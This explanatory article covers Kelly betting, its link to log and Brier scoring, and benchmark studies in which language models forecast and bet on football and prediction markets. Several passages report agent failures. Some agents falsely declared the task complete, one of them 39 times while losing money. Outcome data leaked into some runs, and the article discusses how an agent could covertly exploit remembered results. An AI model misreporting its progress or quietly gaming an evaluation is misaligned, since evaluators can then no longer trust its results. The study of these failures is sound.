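*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that staking a share λ of the Kelly fraction is the same as staking the full fraction on a revised belief, equal to λ times the bettor's own probability plus (1 − λ) times the price. With half-Kelly (λ = ½), this bettor's belief of 70% and the price of 50% average to 60%, which gives the correct stake of 20%. Fractional Kelly can therefore be read as a way of treating the price as evidence. According to *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), Bill Benter, who used a computer model to bet on horse races in Hong Kong, blended his model's probabilities with the public's and then, as a separate step, staked only a fraction of what Kelly's formula gave.

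How far below full Kelly a bettor should stake depends on the size of the errors in the estimated edge. If those errors are normally distributed, the approximation by Aldous and Bruss implies that half-Kelly grows faster on average than full Kelly once the typical error exceeds about 60% of the true edge. Bettors rarely know that ratio, and in preliminary work Aldous and Bruss found it difficult to improve on full Kelly by allowing for error.

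If a bettor's edge is imaginary, no stake size makes betting profitable. Whelan (2023), in *Fortune's Formula or the Road to Ruin?*, simulated bettors with mistaken beliefs on events with five possible outcomes. The bookmaker's probabilities were correct, and its margin cost every bettor 4% of the money staked, so the bettors' losses depended only on how much they bet. Those with the least accurate beliefs risked 6.7% of their wealth per event if they applied Kelly's formula to each outcome separately, and 14.7% if they maximised expected log wealth over all five outcomes together, which is the better method for someone whose beliefs are right. With one event a week, they would lose about 13% of their wealth in a year using the separate method and about 26% using the joint one.

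### People who knew the odds

In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) let 61 people play the coin game for real money. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. Each started with $25 and had half an hour, enough for about 300 flips. They knew that the simulated coin landed heads 60% of the time, and they could bet any amount on either side. The payout was capped at $250, but players learned about the cap only when a winning bet would have reached it.

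In the researchers' simulations, a player who staked a constant 10% to 20% of their money on heads had a 95% chance of reaching the ceiling. Only 21% of the actual players reached it, while 28% went bust, and the average payout was $91. The average stake, 15% of the bankroll, was sensible, but individual players swung between very small and very large bets. Eighteen staked everything on a single flip, some doubled their stakes after losses, and 29 bet on tails more than five times. Only five had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of those still did poorly.

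Participants in this experiment were given the probability, although some may have doubted it, since only three quarters of those who answered a question about it afterwards believed that the coin favoured heads. Their failures were mostly in decision policy. Moon's language models similarly did not apply the threshold even when they had the exact probability that an answer was right.

### From bankroll to log score

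The connection with scoring appears when the Kelly fraction goes back into the two multipliers. Let *c* be the bettor's own forecast, which may differ from the true chance *p*, and let the market sell both sides at fair prices, *q* and 1 − *q*. A bettor who stakes the Kelly fraction for *c* ends the bet with the bankroll multiplied by

*c*/*q* if the event happens

(1 − *c*)/(1 − *q*) if it does not

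In either case, the multiplier is the probability the bettor gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the market gave it. Taking logarithms,

log growth = bettor's log score − market's log score

This holds for every bet, not only on average. MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?* that the log score's infinite penalty for false certainty is accurate for a gambler who goes bankrupt by staking their whole bankroll on the wrong outcome.

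Taking expected values gives

expected log growth = *p* ln(*c*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *c*)/(1 − *q*))

For the coin, with *c* = *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.5, this is the same 0.0201 as before. Grady and colleagues write the expression as the market's distance from the truth minus the bettor's. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected log score lost by reporting one set of probabilities when another is true. A bankroll therefore tends to grow when the forecast is closer to the truth than the price is. A forecaster who always agrees with the price earns nothing, however accurate both are. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the same units to measure the remaining room for improvement, since the growth a bettor loses by not knowing the true probability equals their excess log loss.

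If a bookmaker adds a margin, the formula still works for each bet taken, with *q* as the price paid, but the margin makes that price higher than the market's actual probability estimate and therefore harder to beat.

Agents A and B show how much difference this makes. Suppose each can bet at even odds that its answers are right, but not that they are wrong, and stakes the Kelly fraction, 2*c* − 1, where *c* is its stated confidence. The table also includes half-Kelly staking and an agent that always reports the base rate of 0.60. Each entry is the final bankroll divided by the starting bankroll.

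| Agent | Full Kelly | Half-Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.63 | 2.96 |
| B | 0.057 | 1.35 |
| Always 0.60 | 1.22 | 1.16 |

A and B give the same answers and rank them in the same order of confidence, but A more than quadruples its money while B loses 94% of its bankroll. If they had staked a dollar on every answer, each would have earned two dollars. Most of B's loss comes from item 4, where it staked 94% of its bankroll at a confidence of 0.97 and was wrong.

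The log scores give the same figures. Over ten items, a market at even odds has a total log score of −6.93 and B has −9.79. B is 2.86 behind, so its wealth is multiplied by *e* to the power −2.86, or 0.057. A's total is −4.88, which is 2.05 ahead. That lead would have multiplied A's wealth by 7.8 if it could have bet against its own answers. It gave its last two answers less than an even chance of being right, and both were wrong, but here it could only skip those bets.

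B's half-Kelly result shows that log growth depends on staking as well as forecasting. The identity assumes that a bettor stakes exactly what its forecasts imply, but an agent with a real bankroll may not. KellyBench rewards an agent with the change in the logarithm of its wealth, so the reward depends on both skills. An evaluator who records both forecasts and stakes can separate the two. They calculate the log growth that full Kelly staking would have produced on the same forecasts, and attribute the rest to the agent's choice of stakes. For B at half-Kelly, the forecasts account for −2.86 and the cautious staking for +3.16, for a total log growth of 0.30.

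### Staking rules for other scores

Kelly staking corresponds to the log score, but Gu and colleagues match a betting rule to every strictly proper score. They derive each rule from a convex function *G*, the score an honest forecaster expects at each set of probabilities. The bettor's position in each outcome is the slope of *G* at the forecast *c* minus its slope at the price *q*. This means buying 2(*c* − *q*) contracts on each outcome for the Brier score and ln *c* − ln *q* for the log score, or selling if the number is negative.

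The expected profit then has three parts:

expected profit = (forecaster's score − market's score) + divergence − liquidity loss

Here a higher score is better. The divergence measures how far the forecast is from the price and is never negative. For the Brier score, it is the sum of the squared differences. The liquidity loss is the extra cost incurred when a large order moves the price. If the divergence covers that cost, a forecaster with a better expected score than the market is guaranteed a positive expected profit, even though nobody knows the true probabilities. A second theorem shows that the matched rule is essentially the only one with this guarantee, since any other rule that has it must take nearly the same positions, up to scale, when the forecast is close to the price.

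Gu's team use an example with three outcomes to show that an accurate forecaster can lose money with Kelly betting. At fair prices, a Kelly bettor divides the whole bankroll among the outcomes in proportion to their forecast probabilities. The bankroll is then multiplied by the forecast probability of the outcome that occurs, divided by that outcome's price.

| Outcome | Forecast | Price | True chance | Kelly multiplier |
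|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.4 |

The forecast's total squared distance from the truth is 0.918, and the market price's is 0.980, so the forecaster beats the market on the Brier score. Yet the bankroll is multiplied by 0.72 on average, an expected loss of 28%. The Brier-matched rule has an expected profit of 0.14 per unit of scale.

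Gu and colleagues blame the loss on Kelly's assumption that the forecast is the truth. But the forecaster also has a worse expected log score than the market. The forecaster's score minus the market's is 0.1 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 3.2 + 0.8 ln 0.4, or about −0.64. Both gave far too little probability to the third outcome, but the forecaster gave it 4% and the market gave it 10%. The forecaster still has a better expected Brier score because it also moved 16 points away from the overpriced first outcome. Kelly staking follows the log score, so the forecaster loses money despite its better Brier score.

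Kelly betting has a guarantee of the same kind. If a forecaster beats a fair market on the expected log score, its expected log growth is positive. Its expected profit is then positive too, because the average of a quantity is never less than the exponential of its average logarithm. The forecaster in the example loses to the market on the log score, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. When the forecast and the price are close, the Kelly positions are almost identical to those matched to the log score, as the second theorem requires.

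### Tests on AI forecasts

Gu's team applied the rules to 94,453 archived forecasts on events from the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. The forecasts came from 18 forecasters built on frontier models, some of which used the same model with different prompts. The simulation used recorded buying and selling prices and assumed that the bets did not move them. Under the Brier-matched rule, the best forecaster, a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, returned 38.9% on the money staked. Claude Fable 5 returned 29.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 26.7%. Eight of the 18 lost money, though none lost more than 7%.

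Five forecasters beat the market on the Brier score by a statistically clear margin, and all five made a profit. Their profits are unsurprising because the profit formula also holds for realised results, so a forecaster that beats the market on this score cannot make a loss in a simulation without liquidity costs. Other forecasters profited without being accurate, because the divergence term can outweigh a poor score. One version of GPT-5.5 scored worse than the market, which lowered its return by 15.4 percentage points, but the divergence term added 32.2 points, for a gain of 16.8%.

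Good calibration did not guarantee a profit. In another set of forecasts, seven models with an average calibration error of 0.024 lost 8.6% of the money staked, while three with an average error of 0.082 lost 7.2%. The better-calibrated group's forecasts were mostly close to the market price, but those that differed sharply from it were usually wrong.

The team also reports that Kelly staking wiped out the bankroll for many of the models, but this comparison is weak evidence against Kelly. The Kelly runs compounded one bankroll, while the other rules divided a fixed budget, so the returns have different bases. The results were also very unstable, and for GPT-5.6 Sol, Kelly beat the Brier-matched rule by more than 1,200 percentage points. The formula in the paper's appendix stakes |*c* − *q*|/(1 − *q*) of the bankroll in both directions, with borrowing allowed above 100%. This is correct for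 a bet on an outcome, but the stake for a bet against it should be (*q* − *c*)/*q*. At a price of 0.95 and a forecast of 0.80, the correct stake is 16% of the bankroll, while the printed formula gives 300%. If the simulation applied the formula as printed, it overbet heavily in cases like this.

In a live trial, the researchers gave Gemini 3 $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours, the agent updated its forecasts and adjusted its holdings towards the Brier-matched positions. It filled 236 orders in 129 markets, paid $26.31 in fees and finished with $360.67, a gain of 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return was 24.2%. The trial shows that the rule can operate with real spreads, fees and partly filled orders. The researchers do not treat it as reliable evidence of an edge, and such a short, small trial could hardly provide that.

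### When log growth is the wrong yardstick

Maximising expected log wealth assumes a particular attitude to risk, and the economist Paul Samuelson objected for years to recommending Kelly's rule to people who do not share it. Staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, known as fractional Kelly, corrects only roughly for greater risk aversion. For a bettor with twice the relative risk aversion of log utility, Whelan's formula gives almost exactly half the Kelly stake on the 60% coin, but 43% of it when the price is 0.10 and the bettor's probability is 0.20, and 57% when the price is 0.80 and the probability is 0.90. Other users should be less cautious than Kelly because the budget they bet with is only part of their wealth. Haghani and Dewey point out that this was true of their players' $25, and a company that gives an agent a small budget is in much the same position.

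Log growth also assumes that bets repeat and that winnings can be reinvested. When only one flip of the 60% coin is left, staking 20% of $25 gives an expected $26 and staking all of it gives $30, and a loss cannot reduce later stakes. *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game* solves Haghani and Dewey's game exactly, with its ceiling and its 300 flips, and finds that the strategy with the highest expected payout averages $246.61, compared with roughly $240 from constant staking. The gap is much larger when there are fewer flips. Kelly described a gambler whose wife let him bet a dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. Such a gambler should maximise expected profit, and so should an agent whose budget resets before every bet, as in the World Cup experiment. Scoring that agent by log growth would penalise it for risking losses that do not carry over to later bets.

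Kelly growth's most serious limitation for evaluating AI agents is that it requires a price, and nobody quotes odds on whether an agent will fix a particular software bug. An evaluator can invent even odds, but if the agent can bet on either side and stakes by Kelly's rule, its growth per item equals its log score plus ln 2. The bankroll then adds no information beyond the log score. It does add information when the agent picks its own stakes, but the result still depends on the invented odds. For example, at a price of 0.60 instead of 0.50, the agent that always reports 0.60 would never bet and would not make its 22% gain.

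Another option is to let the systems under test set the price by betting against each other. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that in a market of Kelly bettors, the price is the average of their forecasts weighted by wealth. Each outcome shifts wealth between the bettors exactly as Bayes' rule would shift belief between rival hypotheses. If A and B started with equal bankrolls and bet against each other on the ten answers, A would end up with 99.3% of the money. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) proposes such contests for forecasts that change during an event, such as a team's chance of winning a match. In its simulations, the bankrolls generally distinguished a correct model from an incorrect one more accurately than average log or Brier scores did. With only one forecast per event, the bankrolls would rank the models exactly as their total log scores do, so the advantage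 must come from betting on the updates. The contest needs no outside price, but a model's growth then depends on its opponents, so A's winnings show only that it forecast better than B.

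## What happened when language models were given a bankroll?

Measuring Kelly growth requires a price for every bet, and betting markets supply one. Between October 2025 and July 2026, four research teams used these prices to test language models. The teams left different parts of the work to the models, which affects how far anyone can trace a loss to bad forecasts, bad stakes or mistakes in placing the bets.

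### Who did what

KellyBench leaves nearly everything to the model. Grady and colleagues, at the company General Reasoning, simulated the 2023–24 English Premier League season over 120 matchdays. On each matchday, the model sees the fixtures and the odds shortly before kick-off. It can bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or whether a match will have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It has match results since 1993, player statistics since 2008, and an offline computer for building its own forecasting programs. After each matchday, it receives the new results and statistics.

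The log-wealth rewards for each matchday add up over a season to the logarithm of the ratio of final wealth to starting wealth. The odds include a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%. The agent must place at least one bet per matchday, which is meant to stop it from sitting out the season, but it can stake as little as a penny.

In the World Cup study, the four assistants gave probabilities and chose a stake of up to 100 dollars per match, and the researchers calculated the winnings. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed rule to set the stakes instead. On its benchmark, Prophet Arena, every model reads the same news summaries and market prices and returns only probabilities. The rule then spends one dollar on each market.

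In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models each traded a 10,000-dollar account of real money on the exchange Kalshi for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model could search the web, review its holdings and place orders. It could commit no more than 15% of its account to any one market.

| Experiment | Forecasts | Stakes | Placing the bets |
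|---|---|---|---|
| KellyBench | model, using programs it writes | model | model, in a simulation that accepts every valid bet |
| World Cup study | model | model, up to $100 per match | researchers |
| Prophet Arena | model | fixed rule, $1 per market | researchers |
| Prediction Arena | model, but no scored probabilities | model, up to 15% per market | model, on a live exchange |

### Who made money

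Grady's team ran each of five models through the season five times. The next table gives returns on the starting bankroll. The last column gives the model's log loss minus the market's on the bets the model placed. Log loss is the log score with its sign reversed, so a positive number means that the market's probabilities were better.

| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs | Mean number of bets | Log-loss gap |
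|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 115 | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 202 | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 221 | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 360 | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 178 | +0.080 |

Only three of the 25 runs made money, and six ended in bankruptcy. The ranking uses mean return, which counts bankruptcy as a 100% loss that a few lucky runs can partly offset. It would look different under the benchmark's own reward, which is logarithmic. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one bankruptcy would make a model's average reward minus infinity however well its other runs went.

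All six accounts in Prediction Arena also lost money on Kalshi. GLM-4.7 lost the least (16.0%), followed by Grok 4.20 (20.0%), GPT-5.2 (20.5%), Claude Opus 4.5 (25.9%), Gemini 3 Pro (30.5%) and Grok 4.1 Fast (30.8%).

From 9 February, the same models also traded on Polymarket, where they could search for markets themselves instead of choosing from a list of 29 series. They lost only 1.1% there on average. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks, but that figure looks too large. The Kalshi accounts had lost 13.8% on average by 14 February and finished 24% down, so they lost about 12% of their remaining money over the last three weeks. The models may also have risked less on Polymarket. Grok 4.1 Fast never traded there, and Grok 4.20 made only 18 trades.

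Three of the four World Cup assistants made a profit, but the size of their returns depends on whether they are measured against the money staked or the money available. As a share of the money staked, Grok gained 10.3%, ChatGPT 8.0% and Gemini 3.7%, while Claude lost 18.1%. As a share of the 10,400 dollars that each could have staked over 104 matches, Grok gained 6.3%, Gemini 3.1% and ChatGPT 1.1%, while Claude lost 2.6%. The flat bet on favourites gained 10.0% on either measure, so Grok roughly matched it per dollar staked but earned much less per dollar available.

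### Were the forecasts better than the prices?

On KellyBench, all five models' forecasts scored worse than the market's, which Grady and colleagues consider the fundamental reason for the losses. The link between log score and Kelly growth gives a rough idea of how much this gap matters. GPT-5.4 trailed the market by 0.016 per bet over 115 bets, or 1.84 in total. Full Kelly staking at fair odds would have multiplied its bankroll by *e* to the power −1.84, or about 0.16, a loss of 84%. The same calculation gives a loss of 96% for Claude Opus 4.6, which placed more bets. The two models actually lost 8% and 11%, respectively. The calculation is approximate because it multiplies averages taken over several runs and treats every bet as separate, but the difference is large enough to suggest that small stakes prevented most of the losses the forecasts could have caused.

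For example, in one run, Opus bet on the opening-day match between newly promoted Burnley and Manchester City, the reigning champions. Burnley's odds were 8, which implied a chance of 12.5% at most, but the agent's program gave them 40.1%. Full Kelly would have staked 32% of the 220-pound bankroll on Burnley. The agent used a quarter of the Kelly fraction and staked 17 pounds, or about 8%, plus 11 pounds on two other bets on the match. It lost all three. Staking a quarter of Kelly was equivalent to staking full Kelly on a forecast of 19.4%, which is well above 12.5%, so even the reduced stake relied too heavily on the program's forecast.

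Promoted teams were a common source of error. Luton Town had last played in the top division in 1992, before the match data begins, and 22 of the 25 runs had no general method for handling such teams. In one run, GLM-5 found that its apparent edge on Luton was an artefact and added a rule to skip the club's matches, but it kept betting on the other two promoted clubs. Systematic errors about draws or long shots also affected 22 runs. In seven runs, information about the outcomes leaked into the agent's tests or predictions, and one of these tests showed a return of 9,858%.

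The World Cup assistants, which did not have to build a forecasting program, gave probabilities much closer to the market's. The market had the best Brier score, at 0.4688, and Claude was just behind at 0.4705, but on log loss Grok (0.803) and Claude (0.806) were slightly better than the market (0.807). At fair odds, Grok's lead of 0.004 per match would have multiplied a Kelly bettor's bankroll by about 1.5 over the tournament. The odds on offer had a margin of about 5%, which could easily wipe out that gain. Ding and colleagues also found that all four assistants were underconfident about their top picks. Gemini was the best calibrated on these picks but had the worst Brier score.

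Prophet Arena has a much larger sample, with 1,367 events comprising 72,136 markets, all resolved before 11 October 2025. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.184 and the market's was 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5 was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.042 compared with the market's 0.069, but betting on its forecasts returned only 94.3 cents per dollar spent.

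The betting rule explains part of this loss. For each market, it compares the expected payout per dollar of the Yes and No contracts and buys the better one, even if both are bad. Suppose that a model forecasts 50% and each contract costs 52 cents. Either purchase has an expected payout of 96 cents per dollar, so a sensible trader would decline, but the rule buys anyway. A forecaster that simply copied the market's probabilities got back 89.9 cents. GPT-5's forecasts were therefore worth about four cents per dollar more than copying, although the uncertainty on each figure is also about four cents. (Copying isn't a neutral baseline either. It makes both contracts look equally good, and the rule as written then always buys Yes.)

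Later models did better in the simulation by Gu and colleagues. Most forecasters avoided a loss under a rule that set smaller stakes the closer the forecast was to the price. The losses in Prophet Arena, which tested models from 2025, are therefore a poor guide to how well current models can handle the same kind of question.

The comparison with the market also depends on timing. Yang and colleagues found that some models had better Brier scores than the market well before an event resolved, but the market overtook them in the last hours as traders reacted to news. They excluded forecasts from the final three hours because those mainly test access to fresh information.

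Prediction Arena has no equivalent measure because it did not score the models' probabilities. It uses the win rate instead, which is the share of positions held until the market resolved that made a profit. The win rate ranged from 15.4% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 51.9% for Grok 4.20, and the paper treats this kind of accuracy as the main driver of success. But the win rate ignores the price of each contract. A trader who pays 10 cents per contract and wins 20% of the time doubles the money on average, while one who pays 90 cents and wins 80% of the time loses 11%. GLM-4.7 lost the least money with a win rate of 30.9%, and GPT-5.2 lost more with 48.0%. Weather markets also made up between 71% and 97% of each model's resolved positions, so the Kalshi experiment mostly tested weather betting.

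### How the models chose their stakes

Most models on KellyBench mentioned the Kelly criterion in their reasoning, but far fewer used it. In nine of the 25 runs, the agent placed its bets without a Kelly rule or any other principled way of sizing them. In seven, it had written code for the Kelly formula but never called it. GPT-5.4 discussed Kelly at length and then staked fixed percentages of its bankroll, apparently with little harm to its results. One Gemini run calculated its stakes from a constant bankroll of 200 pounds instead of the current one, so its winnings could not compound. Another staked 38% of its bankroll across 13 bets on the second matchday and never recovered.

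In the World Cup study, Ding and colleagues correlated each assistant's stakes with its confidence (the probability it gave to its chosen outcome) and its claimed edge (that probability minus the market's). Grok's stakes correlated strongly with its confidence (*r* = 0.85) but only weakly with its claimed edge (*r* = 0.13). The correlations with confidence were 0.54 for Gemini and 0.53 for ChatGPT. Claude's was −0.20, because it put more money on outcomes it considered less likely when it thought the odds were generous.

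The researchers call Grok's pattern Kelly-like, but the correlations support this only weakly. A Kelly bettor who gives a favourite an 80% chance of winning stakes nothing if the odds also imply 80%. Grok's probabilities followed the market's almost exactly, so staking more when it was more confident largely meant betting more on heavier favourites. That paid well in a tournament where favourites won more often than their odds implied.

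Because the budget reset before each match, an assistant would have maximised its expected profit by staking the full 100 dollars on any bet it considered profitable and nothing otherwise, so the Kelly criterion isn't the right standard here. Gemini came closest to staking the full amount, with an average stake of 84 dollars, a habit that the researchers say inflates variance. Claude's average was 21 dollars.

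Claude's preference for outsiders was not necessarily a staking mistake either, since an outsider at generous odds is a good bet. But Claude seems to have misjudged which odds were generous. It lost 24% of the money it staked against the market's favourite, compared with 14% for ChatGPT and 12% for Gemini. Grok gained 33% on its five such bets, although the paper's text states that betting against the favourite lost money for every agent. Claude's Brier score was almost the same as Grok's, but that score can hide this kind of error. It averages over all outcomes in all matches, whereas profit depends on the few outcomes on which the assistant disagreed with the price and bet.

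A limit on each bet does not prevent an agent from staking too much on one underlying event. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% in Prediction Arena on 6 February, after 17 days of mostly successful weather and financial trades. Five days later, its account fell by 9% in a few hours because several related positions resolved against it at once. The 15% cap applied to each market separately, as if the risks were unrelated. A Kelly bettor would have considered the positions together, since several bets on the same weather system are closer to one large bet than to several small ones.

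### Bets that went wrong in the placing

Some losses on KellyBench came mostly from errors in carrying out the task rather than from forecasts or a staking rule. Agents failed to use the betting tools correctly in 13 of the 25 runs, and in eight they declared the task complete before the season ended. In one run, Kimi K2.5 declared it complete 39 times as its bankroll fell from 220 pounds to 40.

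Another run by the same model ended with an accidental bet. Kimi had written a forecasting program but never got it to run, and about fifty of its attempts to send a command failed because of formatting errors. The run was about 16% ahead when a malformed command staked 98% of the bankroll on Burnley against Luton. An evaluator who saw only the final figure would probably have blamed the forecasts or the stake size, but the agent had never used its forecasts or chosen that stake on purpose.

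The published averages probably understate such failures. In an earlier version with three runs per model, Arcee Trinity placed no bets in two of its runs. Two of Grok 4.20's runs got stuck in loops before the season ended, and the third went bankrupt. Grady and colleagues left both models out of the main results because they could not reliably finish the season. Leaving them out makes the comparison of betting strategies cleaner, but it removes the agents whose main weakness was operating the simulation.

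Live trading has costs and constraints that a simulation can leave out. In Prediction Arena, the exchange often rejected orders because nobody was offering contracts at the requested price, so a correct forecast could earn nothing. The gap between buying and selling prices was often two to five cents. An agent that buys at 50 cents and can sell only at 48 loses 4% immediately. At that rate, buying and selling with the entire account six times would lose 22%, about as much as these models lost, even if every forecast were as accurate as the market price. This cost matters because the agents closed between 51% and 83% of their positions early. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that spreads, fees and missing counterparties make it hard to separate forecasting accuracy from execution.

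### Retraining and giving up

The agents on KellyBench received new data after every matchday, but in seven runs they never retrained their forecasting program after first fitting it. Runs in which the agent adapted fully during the season lost 11.1% on average, compared with 49.6% for partial adaptation and 70.0% for none. Part of this difference must come from the models, because the fully adaptive runs came mainly from GPT-5.4 and Opus, which were also better in other ways. The evidence from runs of the same model is mixed. The one Gemini run that retrained gained 33.7%, while the other four lost an average of 91%. But Opus made its best return, 21.5%, with a program it left unchanged all season.

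Agents also failed to act on what they had learned. In one run, GLM-5 wrote three critiques of its own performance. It correctly attributed its losses to using a fixed 25% probability for draws and overestimating home advantage, but it changed neither.

Sometimes the most sensible response to having no edge was to stop betting seriously. In one run, GPT-5.4 compared its log loss with the market's, found it slightly worse (0.974 against 0.971), and cut its stakes to a penny for 60% of the matchdays. The Kelly stake without an edge is zero, and a penny is as close to that as the benchmark's rules allow in practice.

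An agent that bet one penny on each of the 120 matchdays could lose at most 1.20 pounds of its 220, or about 0.5%. It would have finished well ahead of all five models' averages without making any forecasts, so the final bankroll doesn't distinguish an agent that never looked for an edge from one that looked and found none. GPT-5.4 also retreated to penny bets, but its choice was more informative because it had first built a forecasting program and tested it against the market.

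### Judging the strategy instead of the result

Grady and colleagues therefore also graded how the agents worked. People with experience at quantitative betting funds helped them write 45 criteria, worth up to 52 points in total. One criterion gives two points for fractional Kelly staking, one for full Kelly and none for anything else. Agents are also graded on whether they let their estimates of team strength change over time, treat promoted teams separately, and allow for the chance that a strategy looks good only because they tried many. The team has published only these four criteria, to keep future models from learning the rubric.

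Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 26.5% of the available points, followed by GPT-5.4 (22.3%), GLM-5 (17.3%), Kimi K2.5 (12.7%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (8.8%). Higher-scoring runs tended to earn better returns. About 8% of the runs with 11 to 18 points went bankrupt, compared with about 55% of those with five points or fewer. Some link between scores and bankruptcy is expected because the rubric directly rewards cautious staking.

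A stronger test is to change the strategy and see whether the return changes. When the researchers gave Opus the rubric, its score rose to 55.0% and its average loss over three runs shrank to 0.7%. Giving it more than 30 research papers on sports prediction did not help, and neither did running the agent in a different software framework. The model apparently benefited from being told which methods mattered, but did not pick them out of the literature on its own. But three runs are few, and the smaller loss could also come from betting less.

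For comparison, a person with two years' experience of football modelling spent a week on the task and gained 5.1%. They tried about 260 features, kept fewer than ten, and placed only 39 bets all season. Their strategy scored 73.1% on the rubric. Its own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money over those bets, so the profit alone is not strong evidence of skill. An AI researcher new to sports betting lost 4.3%. A Dixon–Coles model, a statistical method from 1997 that estimates each team's attacking and defensive strength from past scores, lost 15.4%. Three of the five language models lost more than that.

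### Results a model might remember

The training data of all five models extended past the end of the 2023–24 season, so it may have included the results of the matches they bet on. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote in its reasoning that Manchester City had beaten Burnley 3–0, then decided to rely on its forecasting program instead. The instructions required all agents to follow a rule-based strategy or lose their entire bankroll.

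Grady and colleagues found no sign that agents had exploited such knowledge. They argue that an agent doing so would have changed its strategy opportunistically during the season, and that the models' results were too poor for cheating to be likely. Their reasoning seems convincing for the losing runs, because remembered results should have raised returns, but less so for the three profitable ones.

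Subtler uses of memory would be harder to detect. The season averaged 3.28 goals per match, compared with a historical average of 2.67, and had 82 draws instead of the usual 97. Football forecasters commonly adjust their programs to predict more draws. An agent that remembered the season could leave out this adjustment without saying why, and its bets would all still follow a consistent rule. The team plans to switch to live matches once models perform well. The other three experiments avoid the problem because their models forecast events that had not yet happened.

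### Dividing a loss between its causes

If an agent's intended stakes are recorded along with its forecasts and actual bets, an evaluator can split log growth into forecasting, staking and a third part, execution. The staking part then covers only the stakes the agent intended, and the execution part is the difference in growth between those stakes and the bets it placed.

For example, if we consider Opus's bet on Burnley on its own, full Kelly staking on the 40.1% forecast would have reduced log wealth by 0.38. The agent's 17-pound stake reduced it by 0.08, so cautious staking contributed +0.30. Execution contributed nothing because the bet went through as intended. Kimi's accidental bet reduced log wealth by about 3.9, all of it through execution.

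One bet is not enough to judge the staking rule. If Burnley had won, full Kelly would have added 1.17 to log wealth and the smaller stake only 0.43, so the same caution would have counted as a loss of 0.73. The staking part is meaningful only over many bets, and even then caution should earn credit only if the agent overestimates its edge.

The four experiments allow different parts of this calculation. KellyBench can in principle support all of it, because the agents' programs, reasoning and bets are on record. However, an agent that bets without running its program leaves no forecast to score. The World Cup data includes probabilities, stakes and odds, so anyone can replay the same forecasts with flat or Kelly stakes, but it doesn't cover execution. Prophet Arena separates forecasting from the model's own staking, but it forces a bet on every market.

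Of the four, only Prediction Arena exposes models to real execution costs. It is also the hardest to interpret because it lacks the scored probabilities needed for the first step. Zhang and colleagues list calibration analysis as future work. They also tested four newer models for three days with simulated money, and every order went through. Because the models and dates were different, these results can't be used to calculate how much the original six lost to execution costs. Running one agent's orders through a live account and a simulated one at the same time would measure those costs directly.

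## How many decisions does it take to tell skill from luck?

How well a test shows whether a loss would happen again depends on how many decisions produced the loss and how much luck each one involved. Dividing the loss between forecasting, staking and execution doesn't show this. The usual measure of that luck is the standard error, the typical gap between the average result in a test and the average in an endless one. For independent decisions, it equals the standard deviation of one result divided by the square root of the number of decisions. Luck alone puts an average more than two standard errors above zero only about 2% of the time.

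### Growth and return

Under Kelly's rule, a bettor with a 55% chance of winning at even odds stakes 10% of the bankroll. A win adds 0.095 to log wealth and a loss subtracts 0.105. The mean gain is 0.005 per bet, and the standard deviation is 0.10, twenty times as large. It therefore takes about 1,600 bets for the mean to be two standard errors above zero, by which time the typical bankroll has grown roughly 3,000-fold. After 100 bets, 31% of such bettors have less money than they started with.

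Flat stakes reveal the same edge sooner. A dollar on each bet earns 10 cents on average, with a standard deviation of about a dollar, so 400 bets are enough to tell the edge from luck. Showing that a bettor has an edge is easier than showing that its bankroll will grow, because flat stakes make a profit on average at any win rate above 50%, while a bettor who stakes 10% of the bankroll each time must win more than 52.5% of the bets to make it grow.

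| Chance of winning at even odds | Kelly stake | Bets needed, flat profit | Bets needed, Kelly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4% | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 55% | 10% | 400 | 1,600 |
| 60% | 20% | 96 | 390 |

Near even odds, a bettor with an edge of δ needs roughly 1/δ² bets for the expected profit to reach one standard error and 4/δ² for it to reach two, so halving the edge quadruples the number of bets needed. Even after 4/δ² bets, half the bettors with that edge will fall short of two standard errors through bad luck.

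After 100 equal-sized bets near even odds, the return on the money staked has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Longer odds increase this error. For contracts bought at a fair price *q*, the standard deviation of the return per dollar staked is √((1 − *q*)/*q*). After 100 bets, the standard error is therefore 30 points at a price of 10 cents and 5 points at 80 cents.

The World Cup returns look less impressive by this standard. The standard errors below are rough estimates from each assistant's hit rate and number of bets. They are probably too small because they treat all of an assistant's bets as having the same stake and odds.

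| Assistant | Bets | Return on money staked | Rough standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 104 | +10.3% | 8 points |
| ChatGPT | 55 | +8.0% | 14 points |
| Gemini | 103 | +3.7% | 8 points |
| Claude | 73 | −18.1% | 14 points |

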